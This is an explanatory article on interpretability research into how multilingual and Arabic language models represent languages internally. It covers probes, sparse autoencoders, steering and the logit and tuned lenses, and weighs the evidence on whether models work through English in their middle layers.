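# How multilingual and Arabic language models represent language and meaning internally

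## How language models work inside, and what is special about Arabic

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose the training data and procedure, but they do not assign one part of the network to Arabic and another to English. The network's arrangement of languages forms during training, and researchers in the field of interpretability have to discover it afterwards. The mechanistic branch of this field, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour.

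Researchers who study multilingual models ask how a single set of weights can handle many languages. The model could store each language separately, or it could represent meaning in a common form and convert it into a particular language near the end of its processing. Researchers also ask whether findings from English hold for other languages, since much of the early work used English text.

Arabic is a good language for studying both questions, because models still handle it less well than English. On MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark, Arabic accuracy trails English by 14.7 percentage points for Llama-3.3-70B, 7.8 for Gemma-3-27B and 6.9 for Qwen3-32B, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic models. These scores do not show what causes the gap. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than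 40 Arabic benchmarks and lists what they miss, including conversations of several turns, mixing of Arabic with English or French, and dialects such as Sudanese and Mauritanian. All the gaps it names are in benchmarks. It does not claim that internal analysis of Arabic models is lacking, though it has sometimes been cited for that claim.

### One Arabic sentence through a model

Suppose a model receives the first two words of the sentence كتب الولد رسالة (*kataba al-waladu risālatan*, "the boy wrote a letter") and has to supply the third. The sizes given for each step are those of the 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model. It is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for chat models, and produces text one piece at a time in the order the text is stored.

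First a tokenizer, a program separate from the network, cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary of, in this case, 250,624 entries. A common word such as كتب may be a single token, while الولد ("the boy") may split into the article ال and the noun ولد. With that split, the phrase كتب الولد enters the network as three tokens. The network then looks up each token's row, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a large table called the embedding matrix. The row for كتب is the same in every sentence, and later steps add the context.

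The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. The model has 36 layers, and each one makes two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, they are:

x ← x + Attention(x, earlier tokens)

x ← x + FeedForward(x)

The hidden state is the value of x for one token after a given layer. Three tokens and 36 layers give 108 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Most experiments either measure some of these vectors or change them. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, information that layer 5 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it.

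Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v for every token. To score a token against itself and each earlier token, the head takes the product q·k of its query and their keys, and divides it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The hidden state at ولد can therefore include the information that a verb of writing came before it. The 7B model has 32 query heads in every layer, and each group of four shares the same keys and values.

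The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the hidden state, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number:

FeedForward(x) = a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₙ(x)wₙ

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by the output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Here رسالة should score well, and so might جواب (*gawāb*), an Egyptian word for a letter. The English token "letter" also gets a score. The vocabulary is not divided by language or dialect, so the model chooses the word and its language in the same step. Researchers can also apply the output matrix to a hidden state from the middle of the network, a technique called the logit lens.

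### Finding out what a hidden state contains

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 12 distinguishes Egyptian Arabic from the formal standard. She runs a few thousand sentences of each kind through the model, keeps one hidden state h per sentence at that layer, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for Egyptian sentences and near 0 for the others. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training.

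If the Egyptian sentences come from tweets and the formal ones from newspapers, the probe may separate topics instead of dialects. This is one reason so much work on Arabic uses MADAR, a corpus of travel phrases with the same sentences in the standard language and in the dialects of 25 cities. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (2026) uses it for these parallel sentences.

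Even with perfect data, a probe shows only that information is present. The model may carry traces of Egyptian spelling from the input through all 36 layers without using them in any later computation, and the probe would still score well. Barez and colleagues describe the probing work of 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warn that drawing any further conclusion from the presence of information needs care. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations in hidden activations, not causal variables.

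A probe also requires the researcher to name the property in advance. Researchers can instead break the network into parts first and then work out what each part does. Some language research uses individual neurons as the parts. For instance, LAPE is a score used to find neurons that are active in only one or a few languages. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a problem that Sharkey and colleagues trace through a long line of studies.

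Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small network that a researcher trains on a model's activations, with an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder takes an activation x of, say, 4,096 numbers and produces a much longer list f of perhaps 65,000. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, a sum of the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in f, so nearly all of f is zero for any one token. The few columns with non-zero entries are the features active on that token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. One feature might be active on Arabic text in general, and another on mentions of letters and post in any language. A cross-layer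 transcoder extends the idea to whole feed-forward layers, so researchers can trace paths from feature to feature.

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to sparse coding work from the 1990s, and date their use on models with billions of parameters to about 2024. SAEs' known faults include features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random seed. A feature label is therefore a hypothesis about a direction in the activations and, like a probe result, needs a test of whether the model uses that direction.

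### Changing a run to see what follows

Ablation means removing part of a model to see what gets worse. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, a study of Arabic models, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) multiply a neuron's activation by a factor λ during generation. A factor above 1 amplifies the neuron, a factor below 1 suppresses it, and a factor of 0 ablates it. If ablating a set of neurons ruins a model's Arabic but leaves its English intact, its Arabic output depends on those neurons. If nothing gets worse, the result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may do the same job. Zero can also be an unnatural value for a neuron, so many researchers substitute its average activation.

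Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose two Arabic prompts mean "the capital of Egypt is" and "the capital of Morocco is". The researcher runs the model on both and stores the hidden state at the word for Morocco at one layer, then reruns the Egypt prompt with the stored state in place of the one at the word for Egypt. If the answer changes from Cairo to Rabat, the stored state carried the identity of the country in a form that later layers use. Researchers usually measure the effect with the logit of Rabat minus the logit of Cairo. If this difference is −3 for the Egypt prompt, +4 for the Morocco prompt and +2.6 after the patch, the patch has moved the output 5.6 of the possible 7 points, or 80% of the way. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the information is. The two prompts must line up token by token, which takes some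 planning in Arabic because مصر ("Egypt") may be one token and المغرب ("Morocco") two.

Steering adds a fixed direction to the hidden states while the model generates text. Elozeiri and colleagues obtain the direction for a dialect from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. They subtract the average hidden state of the formal sentence from that of the dialect sentence, and average the differences over all pairs. With invented hidden states of three numbers and only two pairs, the calculation looks like this:

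| | Egyptian | Formal Arabic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (2.2, 0.4, 1.1) | (1.0, 0.5, 3.2) | (1.2, −0.1, −2.1) |
| Pair 2 | (1.8, 0.6, 0.9) | (1.0, 0.5, 2.8) | (0.8, 0.1, −1.9) |
| Mean, the steering vector v | | | (1.0, 0.0, −2.0) |

The small differences in the middle column of numbers come from the individual sentences, and they cancel out. Suppose the model is about to write "I want" and its hidden state is h = (0.8, 1.5, 2.0). Suppose also that the logit of the Egyptian word عايز (*ʿāyiz*) equals the first number and the logit of the formal أريد (*urīdu*) equals the third. The formal word's logit is higher by 1.2, which makes that word about 3.3 times as likely as the Egyptian one. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the new state is (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), and the Egyptian word's logit is higher by 0.3. In a real model, the added vector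 passes through the remaining layers before it reaches the output matrix, and a large α can push the hidden state far outside its normal range and degrade the text.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model relies on that direction when it runs without intervention. Ablation is a more direct test of this.

### What is particular to Arabic

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but it makes up only about 0.5% of text on the web, compared with roughly 46% for English, according to *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Most Arabic speakers use both Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the language of news, schooling and official life across the Arab world, and a regional dialect, which they speak at home and in the street. A dialect can differ greatly from MSA. For example, "I want to go now" is *urīdu an adhhaba al-ān* in MSA, *ʿāyiz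 arūḥ dilwaʾti* in Egyptian Arabic and *bghīt nemshi dāba* in Moroccan Arabic, with no words in common.

Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so the same spoken word can reach a model as different token sequences. Many people also type dialect in Latin letters and digits, a practice called Arabizi, in which *ʿāyiz* becomes "3ayez".

Specialists disagree about how distinct these varieties are. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) looks back on twenty years of building Arabic language resources and counts among his failures the assumption that tools for MSA would work on the dialects with a little adaptation. The tools worked much less well than he expected and failed outright on constructions that MSA does not have. He now regards the dialects as distinct varieties that each need their own resources. Elozeiri and colleagues put more weight on the vocabulary,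 word structure and spelling that the varieties share, and on how fuzzy the boundaries between them are. This disagreement matters for interpretability because methods that locate a model's "French neurons" depend on French being distinct from other languages, and researchers cannot assume the same of Egyptian Arabic.

Arabic builds most of its words from a root, usually of three consonants, and a pattern of vowels and extra consonants around it. The root k-t-b has to do with writing:

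| Word | In Arabic script | Pattern (C = root consonant) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kataba* | كتب | CaCaCa | he wrote |
| *kitāb* | كتاب | CiCāC | book |
| *kātib* | كاتب | CāCiC | writer |
| *maktab* | مكتب | maCCaC | office, desk |
| *kutub* | كتب | CuCuC | books |

Patterns also carry meaning. The one in *maktab* often denotes a place, as in *maṭbakh* ("kitchen"), from a root for cooking. A token is always an unbroken string of characters. A tokenizer can isolate the string "writ" that the English words "writer" and "writing" share, but in كتاب ("book") a long vowel stands between the second and third consonants of the root, so no token inside that word can match the root exactly. A model that connects "book" with "write" through their root must have learned the connection in training. *AraLingBench* (2025) tested more than 30 models on Arabic grammar, word structure and related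 skills, and found that many struggle with these even when they score well on general benchmarks.

Arabic prefixes and suffixes attach directly to the word. وسيكتبونها (*wa-sa-yaktubūna-hā*) is a complete clause written without a space, meaning "and they will write it". *Wa* means "and", *sa* marks the future, *ya-* and *-ūna* together mark the subject "they", and *-hā* means "it". The tokenizer has to split this string, and the splits may not fall between the meaningful parts.

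Ordinary Arabic text also leaves out short vowels. The table has two words spelled كتب, and the same letters can also stand for *kutiba* ("it was written"). Readers choose by context, which often comes after the word. In كتب الولد, for example, the following noun points to *kataba*. A decoder-only model cannot use that noun when it processes كتب, because attention reaches only backwards. The hidden state at كتب must either leave the reading open or encode a guess, and the model can settle on the correct reading only in the hidden states of later tokens. Probing the hidden state at the word itself, which would be reasonable in English, may therefore miss the correct reading.

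The Arabic script matters here because it shares no letters with English. Its direction makes no difference to a model, since computers store letters in reading order. English and French have many strings in common, such as "table" and "nation", so their sentences start out with some identical embeddings. An Arabic sentence and its English translation usually share only digits, some punctuation and the occasional foreign name. When the two sentences have similar hidden states in the middle of the network, shared spelling can hardly explain the similarity, so Arabic is a stricter test of shared meaning than most European languages.

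### ALLaM, Fanar and Jais

Studies of Arabic often use one of three model families built for the language. One of these, ALLaM, began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) and now belongs to HUMAIN, a company of the Saudi Public Investment Fund. The latest version, ALLaM 34B, runs the HUMAIN Chat application (Middle East AI News, *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*). Researchers more often examine the small public version, which was trained from scratch on 4 trillion tokens of English and 1.2 trillion of mixed English and Arabic, according to its model card (SDAIA, *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*). HUMAIN commissioned its newest Arabic model, humain-m3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and it is not part of the ALLaM family (HUMAIN, 2026).

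Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Its current text model, Fanar-27B, dates from March 2026. Abbas and colleagues made it by training Google's Gemma-3-27B on about 120 billion more tokens.

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi develops the Jais models with its partners. *Jais 2* (2026) describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with a vocabulary designed for Arabic, the larger one trained from scratch. Jais 3 followed in October 2026, as the Emirati news agency WAM announced in *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models*. Its six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all start from K2 Horizon, a family of general models. Text in languages other than English made up only about 7% of K2 Horizon's first training stage. *Jais 3* reports that about 19% of the further training data was natural Arabic web text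 and literature, and about 38% was translated or synthetic Arabic.

An "Arabic model" is therefore often an English-heavy model with Arabic added later, so even within one such model it is an open question whether findings about English also hold for Arabic. Published experiments also tend to use older models than the latest releases. Elozeiri and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM, which has 32 layers, and the 9-billion-parameter first-generation Fanar, which has 42 layers and is based on Gemma-2-9B. Jais 3 comes with saved weights from every stage of its Arabic training, so researchers can now compare the same network before and after that training.

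## Do the middle layers work in English?

A popular idea about models trained mostly on English is that they translate an Arabic question into English, find the answer in English, and translate it back in the last few layers. Researchers have tested this mainly by reading words out of the middle layers, and those words are often English even when neither the prompt nor the answer is. Researchers disagree about what this shows.

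### The logit lens, layer by layer

The logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output step before the last layer. For the hidden state h after layer ℓ, it computes

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

Here U is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before U. The result p is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

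Suppose a prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word *fleur* ("flower"), so that the correct answer is 花. To keep the arithmetic small, let the hidden states have three numbers and the vocabulary four tokens, and leave out the rescaling. The rows of the output matrix are:

| Token | Row of U |
|---|---|
| "flower" | (−1, 2, 0) |
| 花 (flower) | (1, 1, 0) |
| "sugar" | (−1, −2, 0) |
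| 糖 (sugar) | (1, −1, 0) |

The first number separates Chinese tokens from English ones, and the second separates flowers from sugar. The third number in a hidden state records which language the prompt asks for, with positive values for Chinese. Since every token has a zero in that place, it has no effect on the logits. Three invented hidden states then give these readings:

| Layer | Hidden state | "flower" | 花 | "sugar" | 糖 |
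|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 0, 2) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Middle | (0, 2, 2) | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Late | (3, 1.5, 0) | 1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 5% |

In the middle layer, the logit of "flower" is −1×0 + 2×2 + 0×2 = 4, and the logit of 花 is 2. After the softmax, the English word is about seven times as likely. The first number of that hidden state is zero, so nothing in it favours English over Chinese. The English word scores higher because its row has a larger second number, so it aligns more closely with the idea of a flower. The logit lens can therefore produce an English word from a hidden state that belongs to no language. The third number has no effect on the lens's output, although the later layers need it to produce Chinese.

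### English words inside Llama-2

The main evidence for an English stage comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, though 0.13% of its two trillion tokens is still 2.6 billion.

A token such as "an" exists in English, French and German, so the lens alone cannot show which language it belongs to. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing prompts with one obvious next word and words that identify one language. In Llama-2's vocabulary they found 139 single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, whose English translation is also a single token. They translated these words into German, French and Russian and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word. This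 left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

The experiment tested each word with three kinds of prompt. The translation prompt gave four words with their translations, then a fifth word for the model to translate. The repetition prompt had the same layout, but the model only had to copy the word. The cloze prompt gave two solved examples, then a description with the word missing, such as a sentence about something used to play soccer and basketball.

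At every layer, the researchers applied the lens to the last token of the prompt and compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English equivalent. Many words outside English take several tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word:

P(language) = sum of p(t) over all t in Start(w)

For "flower", the set Start(w) includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. For Chinese and Russian words, it also includes the bytes that encode the first character.

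In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly and overtook the English word's near the end, with a spike in the last five layers. The pattern was the same for the other languages and in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, however, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together.

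Wendler and colleagues then asked how much of the hidden state the lens was reading. They measured how closely the state lines up with the rows of the output matrix, compared with how closely those rows line up with each other, and called this token energy. In the 80-layer model, translation into Chinese had three phases:

| Layers | Spread of the prediction | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
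| 1–40 | about 14 bits, close to uniform | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle phase, the lens gives a confident English prediction, but most of the hidden state points in directions that have little effect on any token. If the model had simply written the English word into its hidden state, we would expect the token energy to rise at this stage, as it does later for the Chinese word.

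This is why the researchers did not go as far as saying that Llama-2 translates into English. They proposed that the middle layers hold concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word of the requested language. In their view, English may still be a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". The toy hidden state (0, 2, 2) is a simplified version of this account.

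The model's vocabulary may also explain part of the effect. Every Chinese word in the experiment was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Chinese also showed the weakest detour through English in the repetition task. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour shrinks when a language has tokens of its own. Estonian does not fit this explanation well. Only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet in the repetition task the Estonian word overtook the English one in the intermediate layers, much as the Chinese word had.

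Arabic was not among the languages tested. The selection method would have been hard to apply to Arabic because Llama-2's vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, and most of them are for English and other languages in Latin script.

### Whole sentences, and steering with English vectors

Single words after a rigid prompt are a narrow sample of language. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) let four newer models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words for water, lake and sun before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. The lens showed no English equivalent before grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

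To measure this, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences. For every word, they collected the English words the lens produced and asked GPT-4o to find the closest match and rate it from 1 to 5. They counted a word as having passed through English if the rating was 4 or higher. Of the Mandarin words, 71% did so in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs passed through English most often. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in the Llama and Aya models.

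These percentages depend on a generous criterion, because an English word only had to appear among the decoded words, even if the word in the target language was more probable. In one of the worked examples given to GPT-4o, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch *waarop* ("on which"). The difference between content words and grammatical words may also be partly due to how words were matched, since the French *du* combines "of" and "the" and has no single English equivalent. The same test would need an extra step in Arabic, because "and", "the" and "to" are usually prefixes (*wa-*, *al-*, *li-*) attached to a content word.

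In the other main experiment, Schut and colleagues steered the model's output. They wrote sentences containing 72 target words in five languages, then computed a steering vector for each word by subtracting the hidden states of contrasting sentences from those of sentences that contained it. They added this topic vector and a second vector for the output language while the model completed an open-ended prompt that the target word could continue but did not have to. A run counted as a success if the new sentence contained the target word and did not collapse into repetition. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the prompt and the output were in another language. For example, a vector from English sentences about animals was better at making the model mention animals in a Dutch sentence than a vector from Dutch sentences.

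Schut and colleagues argue that this counts against a universal concept space, because vectors from every language should work about equally well if all languages shared the same space. They conclude that the models make semantic decisions in a space centred on English, and present this as a disagreement with Wendler and colleagues.

The steering result is stronger evidence than the readings because steering changes the computation, but the result has another possible explanation. A steering vector is an estimate from a handful of sentences, and a model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences with less noise. Its English vectors could then be the best estimates of directions that all languages use. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, which supports this explanation. The comparison also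 used the best-performing layers, and the English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states of two prompts that asked for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in different languages. The models generally still gave the right answer, with accuracy between the levels for the two languages, and they tended to answer in English. The languages therefore seem to largely share a representation of the fact, while the choice of output language leans towards English. Schut and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right about different things, because a model can encode a concept in several ways and use only one of them when it generates text.

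### Models with another main language

If the English words come from the training data, a model trained mostly on another language should show that language instead. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*. They define a model's latent language as the one whose words the logit lens shows in the intermediate layers.

Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The test set had 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, and excluded any word that Japanese and Chinese write with the same characters. Many of these words take several tokens, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of each word's tokens in sequence, which is stricter than measuring only the probability of a token that could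 begin the word.

| Model | Writing Japanese | Writing French | Writing Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | English and Japanese | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | mainly Japanese | more English than Japanese | more Japanese than English |

The results for LLM-jp suggest that multilingual models do not always work in English. When it repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones, English was almost absent from its middle layers. When it wrote in a language outside its main training mix, its middle layers used whichever of its main training languages was closer to the target language. Swallow did not follow this pattern consistently. In translation between French and Chinese, its middle layers showed more Japanese when the target was French, and Zhong and colleagues could only guess that odd material in its training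 data was the cause.

Swallow is the closest parallel to the Arabic models that start from a general model. Its extra training was overwhelmingly Japanese, but Japanese made up only about 4% of all its training text. English remained readable in its middle layers, alongside Japanese. Fanar-27B, an Arabic model with a comparable history, might show a similar mixture of English and Arabic, but this is only a prediction from the Japanese case. Zhong and colleagues name Arabic as a language they would like to study next.

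They also looked for signs that the latent language affects the content of an answer. They asked the models in Japanese which month the school year begins in Japan. The answer is April, the fourth month. In Llama-2, the intermediate layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start, and the correct answer appeared only near the final layer. "Nine" appeared once in Swallow, at layer 36, and not at all in LLM-jp. The example is suggestive, but it is one question from a small set, and the researchers did not intervene on the model to show that the English latent language caused the early error.

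*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) examines a model with many main languages rather than one. Cohere trained the model, Aya-23-8B, on 23 languages, including Arabic, and aimed for a balanced mix. The paper compares it with Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama-2 adapted to Chinese, using 54 translation tasks in 13 languages, which did not include Arabic.

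In translation from English to Chinese, several languages became readable in layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. In Llama-3.1, English dominated until the final layers. Across all the tasks, the output language affected the readings more clearly than the input language did, making a significant difference for 12 of the 13 languages compared with 7.

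English still had the highest probability in Aya-23's middle layers. The English-to-Chinese example is also a poor test of an English pivot, because the English word was in the prompt and may have been readable for that reason alone. Trinley and colleagues attribute the Japanese signal to relationships between languages, but Chinese and Japanese are not closely related, and the signal may instead come from the many written characters they share. Trinley's team acknowledges that some overlap in tokens probably remained in their data. Zhong and colleagues removed words with such overlap, so their finding that Japanese becomes readable before Chinese output is more secure.

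### The tuned lens

All these studies rely on the raw logit lens, which assumes that the output matrix makes sense when applied to a middle layer. But training only requires the output matrix to work after the last layer. An earlier layer may hold the same information in a different arrangement, and the lens may then produce noise or misleading words. Belrose and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and proposed the tuned lens, which first passes the hidden state through a learned translation:

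p = softmax(U · norm(A·h + b))

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which researchers fit so that p matches the full model's final prediction.

In the toy example, suppose the learned translation for the middle layer turns any state (x, y, z) into (1.5z, 0.75y, 0). The state (0, 2, 2) becomes (3, 1.5, 0), and the reading changes from 88% "flower" to 94% 花. If the prompt had asked for English, the third number would have been −2, and the same translation would have given "flower". The tuned lens therefore reveals information about the output language that the raw lens does not.

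Wendler and colleagues knew of the tuned lens but chose not to use it. They wanted to know whether the model passes through English-like states on its way to a Chinese answer, and a lens trained to predict that answer would remove the evidence. Their reasoning seems right. A Chinese reading from the tuned lens shows that the final answer is already predictable from the middle layer, but it is little evidence of whether the state lies near English words. However, their reasoning does not show that the raw lens is reliable at every layer.

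### A lingua franca or an artefact of the method

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applies the raw lens, the tuned lens and a mixture model to the same prompts and language models, covering up to 12 models and 27 languages. The mixture model compares a hidden state with the typical hidden states of each language. This is the only one of these studies to include Arabic, although the researchers do not single it out when they discuss their results.

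They began with the same kinds of prompt as the earlier work: copying a word, filling in a missing word and translating. There were 414 prompts each for copying and filling in, in six languages, and 16,146 for translation among nine. They also took over the sum over Start(w) from Wendler and colleagues. This measure has several properties that affect how one should read the results:

- It gives credit for a possible beginning of the answer, not for the whole word. The Arabic for "flower" is زهرة (*zahra*). Some tokenizers can split text into bytes, and for these the set includes the first byte of ز, which is also the first byte of 19 of the 28 Arabic letters. Such a token shows that Arabic script is coming, and little more.
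- Words that begin with the same token in two languages count for both. Wendler and colleagues had removed words that overlapped with English, but Bayazit and colleagues kept them. This can blur the line between English and French, though hardly between English and Arabic.
- For some comparisons, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the candidate languages add up to 100%. If the English word has a probability of 0.2% and the Arabic word 0.05%, English receives 80% after rescaling, even though the lens gives almost all its probability to other tokens. The curves for each layer use the original sums and avoid this problem.

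The earlier finding held on these prompts. English words kept a relatively high probability in Llama-2-7B even when English was neither the source nor the target language. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the probability of target-language words rose in earlier layers. This agrees with Schut and colleagues' ranking of Aya-23 and with the general pattern in the Japanese models.

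The methods disagreed on ordinary text, which has no list of correct answers. Bayazit and colleagues stopped at the midpoint of a prompt, generated short continuations from an intermediate layer and used a separate program to identify their language. The prompts included 882 exam questions in ten languages, 90 of them in Arabic and none in English. The raw lens assigned much more probability to English than it had on the controlled prompts. The tuned lens moved probability to the language of the prompt, and the mixture model also favoured that language much more than the raw lens did. In Llama-3.1-8B, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network, the raw lens still assigned a high probability to English, while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question.

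A researcher who used only one of these methods could therefore report that Llama-3.1 works in English or that it works in the language of the prompt, depending on which one they used. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different aspects of the hidden state. They do not decide which method is best, because nobody has independent knowledge of a model's latent language to check the methods against.

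They also followed two models through training, OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English, and Apertus-8B, using ten saved versions of each from about 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens. They counted a confident pivot when a language other than the prompt's received a probability of at least 60%. In OLMo-2, the mixture model showed few such pivots throughout training, while the raw lens showed a moderate number that rose slowly. In Apertus, the results from both methods changed abruptly between roughly 20% and 40% of the way through training, after which a single language dominated the late layers. The two methods seldom agreed on the dominant language in either model at any stage.

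These changes during training suggest that the readings are not purely artefacts of the method. A reading that depended only on the method should stay the same while the model changes. The readings differed little between subject areas. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, did not consistently shift them towards English.

The evidence therefore still supports the claims that English words are unusually easy to read from English-heavy models and that this depends on the model, but not the claim that these words reveal the one language in which a model works. The study by Bayazit and colleagues does not test the steering results of Schut and colleagues, because it made no interventions and all but the smallest of its models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters.

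### Readable English, causal English and reasoning in English

Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The weakest is that English words can be read from the middle layers, and there is good evidence for this in Llama-2 and similar models. This claim concerns where hidden states lie relative to the rows of the output matrix, and the toy example shows that it can be true of a state with nothing English in it.

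A stronger claim is that the model causally uses English, so that removing the English part would change its answer. To test this for Arabic, a researcher would have to find the part of the hidden state specific to English, remove it while the model answers an Arabic question, and check whether the answer gets worse. The removal must leave the concept itself intact, because losing the concept would also make the answer worse. The steering experiments come closest to this test, but adding a direction to the hidden state cannot by itself show that the model depends on that direction in normal use. Activation patching and studies of models trained without English can test this more directly.

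The claim that a model reasons in English is stronger still. It implies that the steps between question and answer follow English words or distinctions, and that something is lost when English lacks the right distinction. Wendler and colleagues propose studying words that cover two concepts for this reason. Arabic has separate words for a father's brother (عم, *ʿamm*) and a mother's brother (خال, *khāl*), as does Turkish (*amca* and *dayı*), while English has only "uncle". If a model translating خال into Turkish kept only the English word, it would have no basis for choosing between *amca* and *dayı*. A model that reliably writes *dayı* must therefore carry the distinction through its middle layers, even if the logit lens shows "uncle" in all of them. The school-year example of Zhong and colleagues instead suggests an American default in the middle layers, although Llama-2 still reached the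 correct answer.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The language of these steps is a separate matter from the language of the middle layers, because the steps are ordinary output and each token has passed through every layer. A model may write its steps in Arabic while the lens shows English words in the middle layers, or write them in English because its developers trained it mainly on English solutions. Trinley and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues in which reasoning models tended to reason in Latin and Chinese characters even when the questions were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. Performance rose by up to 110% when the researchers restricted the reasoning to the scripts a model tended to use. The written steps can affect performance because the model takes them as input for every later token, so English steps can influence an Arabic answer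 whatever the middle layers contain.

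## Testing for a dominant language by the geometry of hidden states

The logit lens and the tuned lens turn a hidden state into words. Researchers can also compare the positions of hidden states without turning them into words. A hidden state of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so at each layer the hidden states for an Arabic text form one cloud of points and those for an English text form another. If a model handles Arabic by way of English, the Arabic points should fall inside the English cloud in the middle layers.

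### One Gaussian for each language

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They studied two 24-layer models, BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters and mGPT with 1.3 billion. English makes up about 30% of BLOOM's training text, and Arabic is one of its larger languages. They tested both models on the same 100 sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. Neither model was trained on Czech or Icelandic.

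The procedure runs separately at every layer:

1. Run the sentences through the model and keep one hidden state per word. If the tokenizer splits a word, average the hidden states of its tokens.
2. Pool the states of all nine languages and reduce their dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Keep just enough directions to cover 98% of the total variance.
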